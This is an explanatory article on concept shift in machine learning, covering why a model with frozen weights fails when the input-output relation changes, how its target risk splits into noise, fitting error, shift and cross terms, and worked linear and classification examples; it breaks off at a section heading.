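# Using a trained model where the true input-output relation has changed: why fixed weights fail and how the loss is calculated

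## What does it mean for the input-output relation to change?

In machine learning, concept shift is a change in how an output depends on the inputs that a model uses to predict it. The weights of a model trained before the change still encode the old dependence, so the model keeps making the same predictions, some of which are now wrong. This can happen when people train a model in one place or period and use it in another. For example, a bank may score this year's applicants with last year's model, or a state agency may use a model that a neighbouring state built.

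### Populations, models and weights

Statisticians treat the cases a model will meet as draws from a population. Each case has inputs X, which somebody records beforehand, and an output Y, which somebody wants to predict. The population is the joint distribution P(X, Y): how often each combination of inputs and output occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how the output varies among cases with the same input. Often the average is enough, so we write f(x) for the average output among cases with input x. If the output is yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, f(x) is the probability of a yes.

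A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a linear model, each weight multiplies one input. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example as the squared difference between the prediction and the output. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small on cases whose outputs are known. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes the average loss on the training data (the empirical risk) from the average loss over the whole population (the risk). Trainers minimise the empirical risk as a stand-in for the risk. Under squared loss, the best possible predictor outputs f(x) at every x, so a flexible model trained on plenty of data ends up close to the f of the population that supplied the data.

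The source is the population the model was trained on, and f_S is its true relation. The target is the population the model is used on, and its true relation is f_T. A frozen model keeps the weights it had at the end of source training. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier to predict whether a person has a job, using census records from West Virginia as the source and Maryland as the target. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

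### Concept shift and covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a single input x and two classes. The chance of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.2)) in both populations, but the inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in the source and around −1 and 1 in the target. An input of 0.2 is therefore much more common in the target, though it has a 73% chance of being class 1 in both. A model that had learned the curve exactly would need no correction. Real models learn the curve well only where they had data, so covariate shift can still cause errors, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them.

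Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper classifier. The stream of articles may be the same everywhere, but which of them count as local news depends on where the newspaper is.

Label shift also changes the data. Each output becomes more or less common while the inputs typical of each output stay the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. Label shift normally alters P(Y|X) too, as the formulas in *TAFFY* (2026) show. Suppose 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough. Someone who coughs then has a 47% chance of being ill when one person in ten is ill, and an 89% chance when half are.

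From here on, concept shift means a change in P(Y|X), which is also called "conditional shift", "Y|X shift" or "posterior drift". Usage in the literature varies. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "concept drift" used for any difference between training and test data, and even a definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. The definition of concept drift in *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) covers any unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) deliberately drops the distinction between "real" drift, in P(Y|X), and "virtual" drift, in the inputs, on the ground that it matters little in practice. The distinction matters a great deal for what a frozen model loses, because a perfectly learned f_S is still correct after a covariate shift but wrong after a concept shift. *Generalization vs Specialization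 under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) mentions the broad usage in a footnote and adopts the narrow one used here.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also require P(X) to stay the same in a concept shift, at least where the inputs cause the output. They set aside cases where both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, which they consider rare and impossible to solve. This restriction simplifies the definitions but makes them harder to apply to real data. Cai and colleagues assume that real shifts mix covariate and concept shift, and most of their method deals with separating the two. A concept shift can therefore occur with or without a covariate shift.

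### How a relation comes to change

The simplest cause is that somebody redefines the output. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) describes a transaction monitor that flags payments above 5,000 units as suspicious, until a revised policy lowers the threshold to 3,000. A payment of 4,000 was normal and is now suspicious, though nothing in its record has changed. Payments of 2,000 and 6,000 keep their labels. How often an old model is wrong depends on how many payments fall between the two thresholds. If 2% of them do, a model that reproduced the old rule perfectly is now wrong on 2% of payments. When a rule is written down, its owner can relabel stored records automatically by rerunning it. Lamaakal did this only for the records that a revision could affect, 14.7% of the history on average, and the updated models reached 92.3% accuracy.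 Many definitions change without a written rule. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of what counts as fashionable and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

In other cases the output keeps its meaning but people or institutions act differently. Receiving food stamps means the same thing in every US state, but *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) notes that each state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different outcomes. Sometimes using the model causes the change. In Dive into Deep Learning's example, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Applicants learn this, and soon all of them wear Oxfords. In a hypothetical case, half the applicants originally wore each kind of shoe, and 95% of the Oxford wearers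 and 80% of the sneaker wearers repaid. After everyone switches, Oxford wearers repay at the old overall rate of 87.5%, but the frozen model still predicts 95%.

The remaining cause is harder to spot, because no definition changes and nobody behaves differently. The output depends partly on an unrecorded variable whose distribution is different in the target population. Suppose that, among cases with the same recorded input x, the output averages 0.9 when an unrecorded yes/no variable U is yes and 0.5 when it is no. These averages are the same in both populations, but the share of cases with U = yes is different.

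| At the same recorded input x | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with U = yes | 20% | 60% |
| Average output when U = yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average output when U = no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output overall | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The bottom row is a weighted average. In the source, f_S(x) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and in the target, f_T(x) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. To anyone who sees only X and Y, the relation between them has changed.

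The gap of 0.16 is the product of two differences: the share of yes cases rose by 0.4, and a yes raises the output by 0.4. A missing variable therefore causes no concept shift at x if it is irrelevant to the output or equally common in both places. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026), which is about applying clinical trial results to other patients, has the same two factors and adds that the observed data generally determine neither. In the example, shares of 50% and 70%, with average outputs of 0.98 for yes and 0.18 for no, also give 0.58 and 0.74, so knowing those two numbers exactly would not be enough to work out how much the share of yes cases changed or how much U affects the output.

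The input-output relation can change when a variable that is not among the model's inputs changes. Widmer and Kubat called such a variable a hidden context. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* describes a real system that learned when to move work off overloaded computers in a cluster. Its only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues. What a long queue meant depended on the hidden context, the mix of jobs running at the time, which kept changing.

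Recording U removes the problem. With U among the inputs, "x and yes" goes with 0.9 and "x and no" with 0.5 in both populations, and only the frequency of each combination differs. The concept shift has become a covariate shift, so whether a change counts as one or the other depends partly on which inputs are recorded. The accuracy drop between West Virginia and Maryland arose this way. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added it back and retrained, still on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. They knew which input was missing because they had removed it, but an analyst facing a real drop has to guess.

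In the toy example, U does not influence the inputs. Reddy and colleagues consider it more usual for a hidden variable to influence both X and Y, and they show that a change in the distribution of such a variable can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift all at once. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear regression on X alone, fitted across environments with different average values of U, has a negative slope.

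Cai and colleagues also list a change in measurement error as a cause. It follows the same pattern if we treat the error as the unrecorded variable. For example, once a gauge starts to read two degrees high, a reading of 20 means a true value of 18.

### Why fixed weights do not respond

A frozen model is a fixed function of x, so given the recorded input from the table, a well-trained one outputs 0.58 in both the source and the target. More source data will not help, because it only brings the output closer to 0.58. *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* (2023) makes the same point about clinical trials that use a prediction model trained on older patient records: even a perfectly learned model of the old patients is wrong for the new ones if an unobserved variable has shifted between the two groups.

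If the distribution of inputs, P(X), is also the same in both populations, then the model's predictions, its confidence scores and every intermediate value in the network have the same distributions in the target as in the source, because x and the weights determine all of them. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of every cat becoming a dog overnight and every dog a cat. If the same pictures kept arriving, nothing in them would reveal the change.

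Monitoring without target labels does not solve this problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on an incoming batch while staying accurate on a small labelled set from the source. If the model can easily do both, the batch probably differs from the source data. The paper proves that, as long as the batch's inputs follow the source distribution, the alarm goes off with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is a level that the user sets and K is the number of calibration runs. With α at 5% and 99 runs, that is 6%. Because the condition concerns only the inputs, the 6% ceiling holds even if every label in the batch has changed. With these settings, the alarm therefore misses a pure concept shift, in which the input-output relation changes but the input distribution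 does not, at least 94% of the time.

The models in that study have frozen weights, but their function from x to prediction can still change. They receive a table of labelled examples with each new case and infer the relation from those examples. If the examples come from the target instead of the source, the predictions change. A language model with worked examples in its prompt behaves in a similar way. For concept shift, a model counts as frozen only if the whole function stays fixed, and an in-context model meets that condition only while its examples still come from the source.

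When P(X) does change, the size of that shift may help to predict the size of the unobserved shift in Y given X. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) finds that it helps when comparing studies of the same effects at different sites. A user could use this to judge how worried to be, but it does not determine f_T.

Outcomes reveal the change, sometimes quickly. Suppose the output in the table is a yes or a no, and somebody checks the outcomes of 100 target cases with that input. About 74 will be yes, while the model predicts 58, a gap of more than three standard errors. In lending, though, it can take years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

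## How is the loss of a frozen model on the new population calculated?

Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) in both the source and target populations. The output is y = 3x1 + x2 plus noise in the source and y = 3x1 − x2 plus noise in the target, with noise variance 1 in both. The populations differ only in the sign of the x2 coefficient.

With unlimited source data, a linear model learns to output 3x1 + x2, and after its weights are frozen it uses the same formula in the target. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, it predicts 4, but the true output in the target now averages 2. Over all cases, its mean squared error is 1 in the source and 5 in the target. In the target, always predicting the mean output of 0 gives an error of 11, and the best possible model gives an error of 1.

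### Noise plus distance from the target relation

To see where the 5 comes from, write a target output as y = f_T(x) + ε. Since f_T(x) is the average output at x, the remainder ε averages zero at every x. The model's error on a case is then ε − (f(x) − f_T(x)), and its square is

(y − f(x))² = ε² − 2ε(f(x) − f_T(x)) + (f(x) − f_T(x))²

The product in the middle averages to zero, because at any given x the gap f(x) − f_T(x) is a fixed number and ε averages zero. (This needs a model that has not been fitted to the target outputs in question, which is true of a frozen model.) Averaging the rest over the target population gives the target risk, which is the model's expected loss there:

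target risk = target noise + mean of (f(x) − f_T(x))² over target inputs

In the example, the noise adds 1 to the risk. The gap between the frozen model and the new relation is (3x1 + x2) − (3x1 − x2) = 2x2, whose square averages 4, so the frozen model's risk is 5. For the constant predictor, the gap is −(3x1 − x2), whose square averages 9 + 1 = 10, so its risk is 11.

Target noise is variation in the target that the recorded inputs do not determine, so no predictor using only those inputs can get its expected loss below it. The rest of the loss is the excess risk. Papers differ on whether the loss they report includes the noise. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) includes it in the test error, while Nguyen and colleagues leave it out of their "prediction risk". The frozen model above would score 5 with the noise included and 4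 without it.

### The part that source data cannot remove

The gap between the model and the target relation has two causes, since training may have missed f_S and f_S may differ from f_T:

f − f_T = (f − f_S) + (f_S − f_T)

Squaring both sides and averaging over target inputs gives

excess risk = mean of (f − f_S)² + mean of (f_S − f_T)² + 2 × mean of (f − f_S)(f_S − f_T)

The mean of (f − f_S)² is the source fitting error. More source data, a better architecture or longer training can reduce it. It is averaged over target inputs, so it is large if the model is inaccurate on inputs that are rare in the source but common in the target.

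The shift term is the mean of (f_S − f_T)². It does not depend on the model f, so source training cannot change it. When the model has learned the source perfectly, the shift term is the whole excess risk, which is why the excess risk in the example stays at 5 no matter how much source data there is.

The last part, the cross term, can be positive or negative. It is negative when the model's errors in fitting the source happen to move it toward the target. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, makes such errors in the example. With a penalty of 0.25 times the sum of squared weights and unlimited source data, it shrinks both weights by a fifth, from 3 and 1 to 2.4 and 0.8. The table compares this model with a perfect fit and with a model whose weights are a fifth too large.

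| Weights on x1 and x2 | Source risk | Source fitting error | Shift term | Cross term | Target risk, with noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2.4 and 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.8 | 4.6 |
| 3.6 and 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4 | +0.8 | 6.2 |

The shrunken model is worse than the perfect fit on the source and better on the target. The shrunken and the inflated model have the same source risk but differ by 1.6 on the target, so source performance alone could not tell anyone which of them to use. (Keeping the 3 and setting the weight on x2 to zero would do better still, with a target risk of 2.)

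The absolute value of the cross term is at most twice the square root of the product of the fitting error and the shift term. With a shift term of 4 and a fitting error of only 0.01, the cross term can raise or lower the target risk by up to 0.4. Two models that look equally good on the source can therefore differ noticeably on the target when the shift is large. Without a shift, the cross term is zero, and a better fit at the target's inputs always means a lower target risk.

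### Linear models

When the model and the target relation are both linear, the excess risk depends only on the weights and on how the inputs vary. Let b be the fitted weights, β_T the true target coefficients and Σ the target input covariance, a grid that holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. For inputs with mean zero,

excess risk = (b − β_T)ᵀ Σ (b − β_T)

With two inputs and weight errors d1 and d2, the added loss is d1² × Var(x1) + d2² × Var(x2) + 2 × d1 × d2 × Cov(x1, x2). In the example, d1 = 0 and d2 = 2, which gives 4. If x2 had variance 9 in the new population, the same wrong weight would add 36, and if x2 never varied, it would add nothing. Correlation between the inputs matters when more than one weight is wrong. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, errors of +1 and −1 nearly cancel and add only 0.2, while two errors of +1 add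 3.8.

For independent inputs with variance 1, Nguyen and colleagues write the shift term using two numbers. The scale ratio κ is the length of β_T divided by the length of β_S, and the alignment cos θ is the cosine of the angle between them:

shift term = (length of β_S)² × (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)

In the example, both vectors have length √10, so κ = 1, and cos θ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The formula gives an error of 10 × (1 − 1.6 + 1) = 4, or 40% of the variance that the inputs explain.

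So far the fitted weights have been fixed numbers, but a different source sample would have produced different ones. Let b̄ be the average of b over all the source samples that could have been drawn. The average excess risk then splits into bias and variance:

average excess risk = (b̄ − β_T)ᵀ Σ (b̄ − β_T) + average of (b − b̄)ᵀ Σ (b − b̄)

β_T appears only in the bias, so, as Nguyen and colleagues point out for ridge regression, concept shift leaves the variance unchanged. Ordinary least squares, given more examples than weights, is right on average about the source (b̄ = β_S). Its bias is therefore exactly the shift term, and the cross term averages to zero. Fitting the example's two weights on 20 source cases adds a variance of 2/17, or about 0.12, so the average risk is 1.12 on the source and 5.12 on the target.

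Biased methods, such as ridge regression, keep a cross term even on average. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) study linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit every noisy training output exactly. The average excess risk of these models is the sum of the shift term, the source bias, the variance and a cross term. Noise in the training outputs increases the variance but doesn't affect the cross term, which depends only on what the method would have learned from noiseless outputs. The researchers set aside the shift term, reasoning that further analysis can't improve it, and focus on the source bias and the variance.

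### Probabilities and yes/no decisions

Classifiers usually output probabilities, and their trainers usually minimise cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose that at some x the target probabilities of the classes are p and the model's are q. The expected loss is −Σ p ln q, and adding and subtracting Σ p ln p turns this into

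expected log loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first sum is the entropy of the target's outcomes, which plays the role of noise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target's distribution to the model's, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The excess risk is the mean of this divergence over target inputs. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, define test error as this divergence, without the entropy.

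The excess also splits exactly when it is a KL divergence. It is the mean of Σ p ln(p/p_S), which is the shift term, plus the mean of Σ p ln(p_S/q), where p, p_S and q are the target, source and model probabilities. The second term is zero if the model learned the source perfectly, and negative if its errors give target outcomes a higher average log probability than p_S does. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.58 in the source and 0.74 in the target, as in the earlier example with an unrecorded variable. A model that learned the 0.58 exactly has an excess of 0.056, while one that wrongly learned 0.65 has an excess of only 0.019.

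Log loss penalizes overconfidence much more than squared loss does. If an outcome that was 99% certain in the source becomes a coin toss in the target, the frozen model's excess loss is 1.61 under log loss and 0.24 under squared loss. As the old probability approaches 100%, the excess grows without limit under log loss but never exceeds 0.25 under squared loss.

Often only the decision matters, and the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Let η be the target probability of class 1 at x. Predicting class 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η, and predicting class 0 is wrong with probability η. The best target classifier picks the likelier class, and picking the other one raises the error probability by the difference between the two, |2η − 1|. Hence

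excess error rate = mean of |2η(x) − 1| over target inputs, counting only those where the model disagrees with the best target classifier

*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) gives an example in which predicting the less likely class adds 0.8 to the expected loss where η is 0.9, but 0.2 where η is 0.6.

If a concept shift never moves the probability across one half, a perfectly learned classifier therefore remains as accurate as any classifier can be on the new population. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give crowdsourcing as an example. Casual workers label images less reliably than experts, but as long as they do better than guessing, the more likely label is the same in both groups. In the payments example, by contrast, η went from 0 to 1 for every payment between the two thresholds, so each mistake there adds the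 largest possible loss relative to the best classifier, 1.

The table gives the loss of a model that still outputs 0.58 at the input where the probability of a yes rose from 0.58 to 0.74.

| Loss | In the source | In the target | Excess part of the target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.026 |
| Log loss | 0.680 | 0.629 | 0.056 |
| Wrong decisions | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0 |

All three losses fell, even though the relation changed and the model did not, because outcomes at this input are easier to predict in the target. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes target risk as source risk plus "the price of changing distributions", which is negative here. The change in loss can also overstate the damage. If the noise variance in the linear example had risen from 1 to 3, the frozen model's risk would have risen from 1 to 7, and 2 of those 6 added points would be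 noise that no model could avoid. Comparing losses before and after the change is therefore a poor measure of concept shift, whether the loss falls or rises.

### Compared with what?

Whether a risk of 5 counts as successful transfer depends on the baseline, and papers use different ones. Cai and Wei compare with the best possible target predictor, and Mallinar and colleagues with the best linear one. In the example, these are the same because the target relation is linear. If the target output also contained the product x1 × x2, the best possible predictor would still have a risk of 1, but the best linear model would have a risk of 2 and the frozen model 6. The frozen model's excess risk would be 5 against the best possible predictor and 4 against the best linear one. The difference of 1 comes from using a linear model, so a linear model trained on the target would have this extra risk too.

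Another common baseline is a model trained from scratch on whatever target labels exist. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) argue for comparing the same algorithm with and without source data. They say that comparing with the best target-only algorithm would mix up the effect of the source data with the difference between two algorithms. They also stress that the effect of the source data depends on the number of target labels. With none, the target-only model is close to random and almost any source helps, but with plenty, even a slightly different source can hurt.

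In the example, least squares with two weights and n target cases has an average risk of 1 + 2/(n − 3) when n is at least 4. With four cases the average risk is 3, which is better than the frozen model's 5. With three or fewer it is infinite, because in some samples the inputs barely distinguish the two weights and the estimates become extremely large. Going from three labelled cases to four therefore turns transfer from a success into a failure, even though the frozen model's risk is still 5.

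A model with infinite risk is very easy to beat, and the problem of weak baselines is not confined to tiny samples. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) pretrained a linear network on a source task, refitted its output weights on target data and compared it with a network trained from scratch. They found that transfer could appear to help even when the source and target coefficients were at right angles, which made the pretrained features useless. For example, with 500 inputs, 510 target cases, a noise variance of 0.04 and target coefficients of length 1, their formulas give an excess risk of about 1 for the transferred model and about 2 for the scratch model. Always predicting zero also gives an excess risk of 1. The scratch model did badly because it had barely more cases than weights and no penalty on large weights. Tahir and colleagues call this effect "anomalous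 positive transfer", and in simulations they eliminated it by regularising the scratch model.

The constant predictor is the easiest to beat of the baselines with finite risk in the example. Nguyen and colleagues use a version of it, since ridge regression with no data sets every weight to zero. The frozen model looks respectable against this baseline because it removes 6 of the 11 points of loss, or 55%, compared with 91% for the best target model.

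| Baseline in the example | Baseline's target risk | Frozen model, with a risk of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 1 | worse by 4 |
| Best linear model | 1 | worse by 4 |
| Least squares on 4 target cases | 3 | worse by 2 |
| Least squares on 3 target cases | infinite | better |
| Constant predictor | 11 | better by 6 |

The sensible baseline for deciding whether to keep a frozen model is whatever one would use instead. Without target labels, one cannot train a replacement or, as *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) notes, calculate a target-only model's error. The frozen model's distance from the best possible predictor, by contrast, measures how much there would be to gain from learning the new relation.

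### Estimating the loss from labelled target cases

In practice, f_T is unknown, so the target risk has to be estimated from data. The procedure is to draw n random cases from the target population, record their true outputs, and average the frozen model's losses on them. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) derives this from the central limit theorem for a model that does not depend on the sample. A frozen model meets this condition unless it was chosen from several candidates because it did well on those same cases.

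In the linear example, the frozen model's errors on the target are normal with variance 5, so its squared errors have a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1. With 400 labelled cases, the standard error of the mean squared error is 0.35, and a 95% interval around an estimate of 5 runs from about 4.3 to 5.7. For an error rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.2 percentage points for a rate of 26% and 400 cases.

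Sources disagree about how many cases these intervals need. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers the normal approximation adequate above 100, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it below a few hundred. Both papers are about scoring language models, but the same statistics apply here. For squared loss, the stricter advice seems wiser because a few very large errors can dominate the average. For losses with a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound that holds at any sample size. With 400 cases, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate is more than 6.1 percentage points above the observed one.

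Comparisons between models are much more precise if both models predict the same cases, because the standard error can then be calculated from the case-by-case differences in loss. For example, suppose the frozen model and its shrunken version have true target risks of 5 and 4.6. If they are scored on two separate samples of 400 cases, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of 0.48, which is larger than the true gap of 0.4. If they are scored on the same 400 cases, the standard error falls to 0.14, and the gap is nearly three standard errors. Pairing helps because the two models make similar mistakes, so most of the sampling noise cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable.

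An analyst can estimate the total loss of 5 from a labelled sample, but also needs an estimate of the noise to split that total into 1 for noise and 4 for excess risk. The usual substitute for the noise is the loss of a good model trained on other cases from the new population. On average that loss is at least as large as the noise, so subtracting it tends to understate the frozen model's excess risk.

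## What if the new relation depends on different inputs?

An output can start to depend on inputs that did not matter before. We can add two recorded inputs, x3 and x4, to the running example, again independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The source relation is still y = 3x1 + x2 plus noise of variance 1, so a model trained on unlimited source data gives x3 and x4 weights of zero. In the target, the relation is y = 3x3 + x4 plus the same noise.

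The frozen model still outputs 3x1 + x2. Its excess risk is the mean of (3x1 + x2 − 3x3 − x4)², which is 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20, while the constant predictor's is 10. Both predictors miss the variance of 10 that x3 and x4 give the output. The frozen model has another 10 of excess risk because its predictions vary with x1 and x2, which no longer affect the output. When the inputs are independent and the two relations share none of them, the frozen model's excess risk is always higher than the constant predictor's by exactly the variance of the frozen model's predictions. This gap grows as the source relation gets stronger.

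### Keeping or suppressing a feature

Usually the new relation keeps some of the old inputs. If the target relation is y = 3x1 + x3, the frozen model has the right weight on x1, a useless weight of 1 on x2 and no weight on x3. The errors on x2 and x3 each add 1 to its excess risk, for a total of 2. Setting the weight on x2 to zero reduces the excess risk to 1. Reducing it further requires a nonzero weight on x3, which can't be estimated from the source data. In a neural network, the hidden layers may never have learned to represent x3 at all. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) covers a different case, in which the target data include a variable that the source data lack. There, certain causal and functional assumptions make it possible to use the new variable without any target outputs.

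Suppression pays whenever a coefficient has fallen far enough. Take a feature with variance v, source coefficient a and target coefficient b. If the inputs are independent, the losses from different features simply add up, so each can be judged alone:

loss if kept = (a − b)² × v

loss if suppressed = b² × v

Keeping the feature is better when (a − b)² < b², which simplifies to a² < 2ab. For a positive a, this means b > a/2. So a feature is worth keeping only if its target coefficient has the same sign as its source coefficient and is more than half as large. The variance cancels, so the rule doesn't depend on how much the feature varies. For a feature with variance 1 whose coefficient falls from 3 to 2, keeping it adds 1 to the mean squared error and suppressing it adds 4. If the coefficient falls from 3 to 1, keeping it adds 4 and suppressing it adds 1.

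The same comparison for the whole model shows that the frozen model beats the constant predictor when κ cos θ is above one half, the threshold Nguyen and colleagues found for ridge regression.

### Rescaling the whole output

Someone who cannot tell which feature changed can still multiply every prediction by a single number c. With independent inputs of variance 1, the excess risk is then

c² × (length of β_S)² − 2c × (β_S · β_T) + (length of β_T)²

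where β_S · β_T is the sum of the products of matching coefficients. This is a parabola in c, and its lowest point is at c = (β_S · β_T) / (length of β_S)², which equals κ cos θ. The excess risk left at that point is (length of β_T)² × (1 − cos² θ). Rescaling can correct the length of the coefficient vector but not its direction.

For the change from 3x1 + x2 to 3x1 − x2, the best c is 0.8, which reduces the excess risk only from 4 to 3.6. The ridge model in the earlier table, with weights 2.4 and 0.8, happens to be this rescaling. It lowers the x1 weight by 0.6, although that weight was already correct, and lowers the x2 weight, which was too high by 2, by only 0.2. The table gives the excess risk for all three targets.

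| Target relation | Frozen model | Best rescaling | x2 suppressed | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 − x2 | 4 | 3.6 (c = 0.8) | 1 | 10 |
| 3x1 + x3 | 2 | 1.9 (c = 0.9) | 1 | 10 |
| 3x3 + x4 | 20 | 10 (c = 0) | 19 | 10 |

Rescaling is attractive because it requires estimating only one number, the slope of a regression of target outputs on the model's predictions. In the first row, estimating that slope from n labelled cases adds 4.6/(n − 2) to the average risk, so rescaling needs at least 14 cases to do better than leaving the model unchanged. With 14 cases, fitting both weights from scratch would give an average excess risk of only 0.18. Rescaling makes more sense for a model with hundreds of weights and a labelled sample too small to refit them.

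### When nobody knows the new coefficient

Without target labels, b is unknown. Suppose we know only that it lies between −r and r. A weight of w then has a worst-case loss of (|w| + r)² × v, which is smallest at w = 0. With r = 1 and v = 1, the worst-case loss is 4 for a weight of 1, 2.25 for a weight of 0.5 and 1 for a weight of 0.

In the average case, the best weight is also zero if the user's beliefs about b have a mean of zero, whatever the shape of their distribution. The expected loss is v times the sum of (w − mean of b)² and the variance of b. The choice of w does not affect the variance, so the best weight is the mean of b.

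Both arguments depend on the symmetry. If the coefficient on x2 was 1 in the source and we think there is a 20% chance that it flipped to −1 and otherwise stayed the same, its expected value is 0.6. Keeping the weight at 1 gives an expected loss of 0.8, suppressing the feature gives 1, and a weight of 0.6 gives 0.64. Suppressing the feature has a lower expected loss than keeping it only if the chance of a flip is above 25%, which follows from applying the one-half rule to the expected coefficient.

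When the range of possible coefficients is lopsided, the choice of performance measure matters. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, score a predictor by how much more variance it explains than a constant. They look for the "maximin" weights, whose smallest gain over all the coefficient vectors that might apply is as large as possible. They prove that these weights are the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the possible coefficient vectors, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the hull includes the origin, the maximin weights are all zero, and no weights are guaranteed to beat a constant.

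In the two-input example, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second is anywhere from −4 to 6. The weights that do best on average are 1 and 1, and their gain over a constant prediction averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12. The maximin weights are 1 and 0, and their gain is always 1. If we instead minimise the worst squared error, without comparing it to a constant prediction, the best second weight is 1, the midpoint of the range. Its worst excess risk is 25, compared with 36 for a weight of zero. So when the range is not centred on zero, giving the second input zero weight is the cautious choice only if the main aim is never to do worse than a constant prediction.

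In practice the possible coefficients come from several source populations or periods. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) explains that a feature's maximin weight shrinks towards zero if its coefficient has different signs in different populations. The guarantee covers only targets whose coefficients lie within the hull of those already seen. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the method to predict the euro–dollar exchange rate's next one-minute move from the last five minutes of returns on 12 financial futures, which gives 60 inputs. Least squares, fitted on more than half a million observations, worked very well early in the training period, less well later, and much worse on the test period. The maximin weights, fitted to do well on the worst of three consecutive blocks of the training data, did about as well on the test period as in training.

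### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, setting one weight to zero leaves the other weights wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a cause X1, an output Y and a consequence X2. X1 has variance σ², Y is X1 plus noise of variance σ², and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. Least squares gives X1 a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, so the prediction depends mostly on the consequence, and the mean squared error is 0.9.

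Now suppose that in the target X2 is pure noise with the same variance as before. The total squared errors, noise included, are:

| Predictor | Target risk |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 35.6 |
| Constant predictor | 20 |
| Weight on X2 set to zero, weight on X1 left at 1/11 | 18.3 |
| X2 dropped, weight on X1 refitted to 1 | 10 |

Removing X2 without refitting the model is barely better than predicting a constant. The weight on X1 was small only because X2 already carried most of the same information, so it must increase when X2 is removed. The new weight on X1 is its old weight plus the weight on X2 times the slope of X2 on X1 in the source, or 1/11 + 10/11 × 1 = 1. This adjustment requires no labels from either population because the slope involves only the inputs, but it assumes that the relation between X1 and Y is the same in both.

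Conversely, a model can learn to neglect the input that it needs in the target population. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) gives an example in which two inputs are copies of one signal, but records often lack one of them and show a zero instead. If the first copy is missing in 99% of source cases and the second in 1%, a linear model puts nearly all its weight on the second. When the rates swap in the target, the model's excess risk is 96% of the signal's variance, compared with 99% for a constant predictor. This is not concept shift, because whichever copy is present equals the signal in both populations. A model that used whichever copy was present would have no excess risk, but no linear model can express that rule.

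### Features that still work

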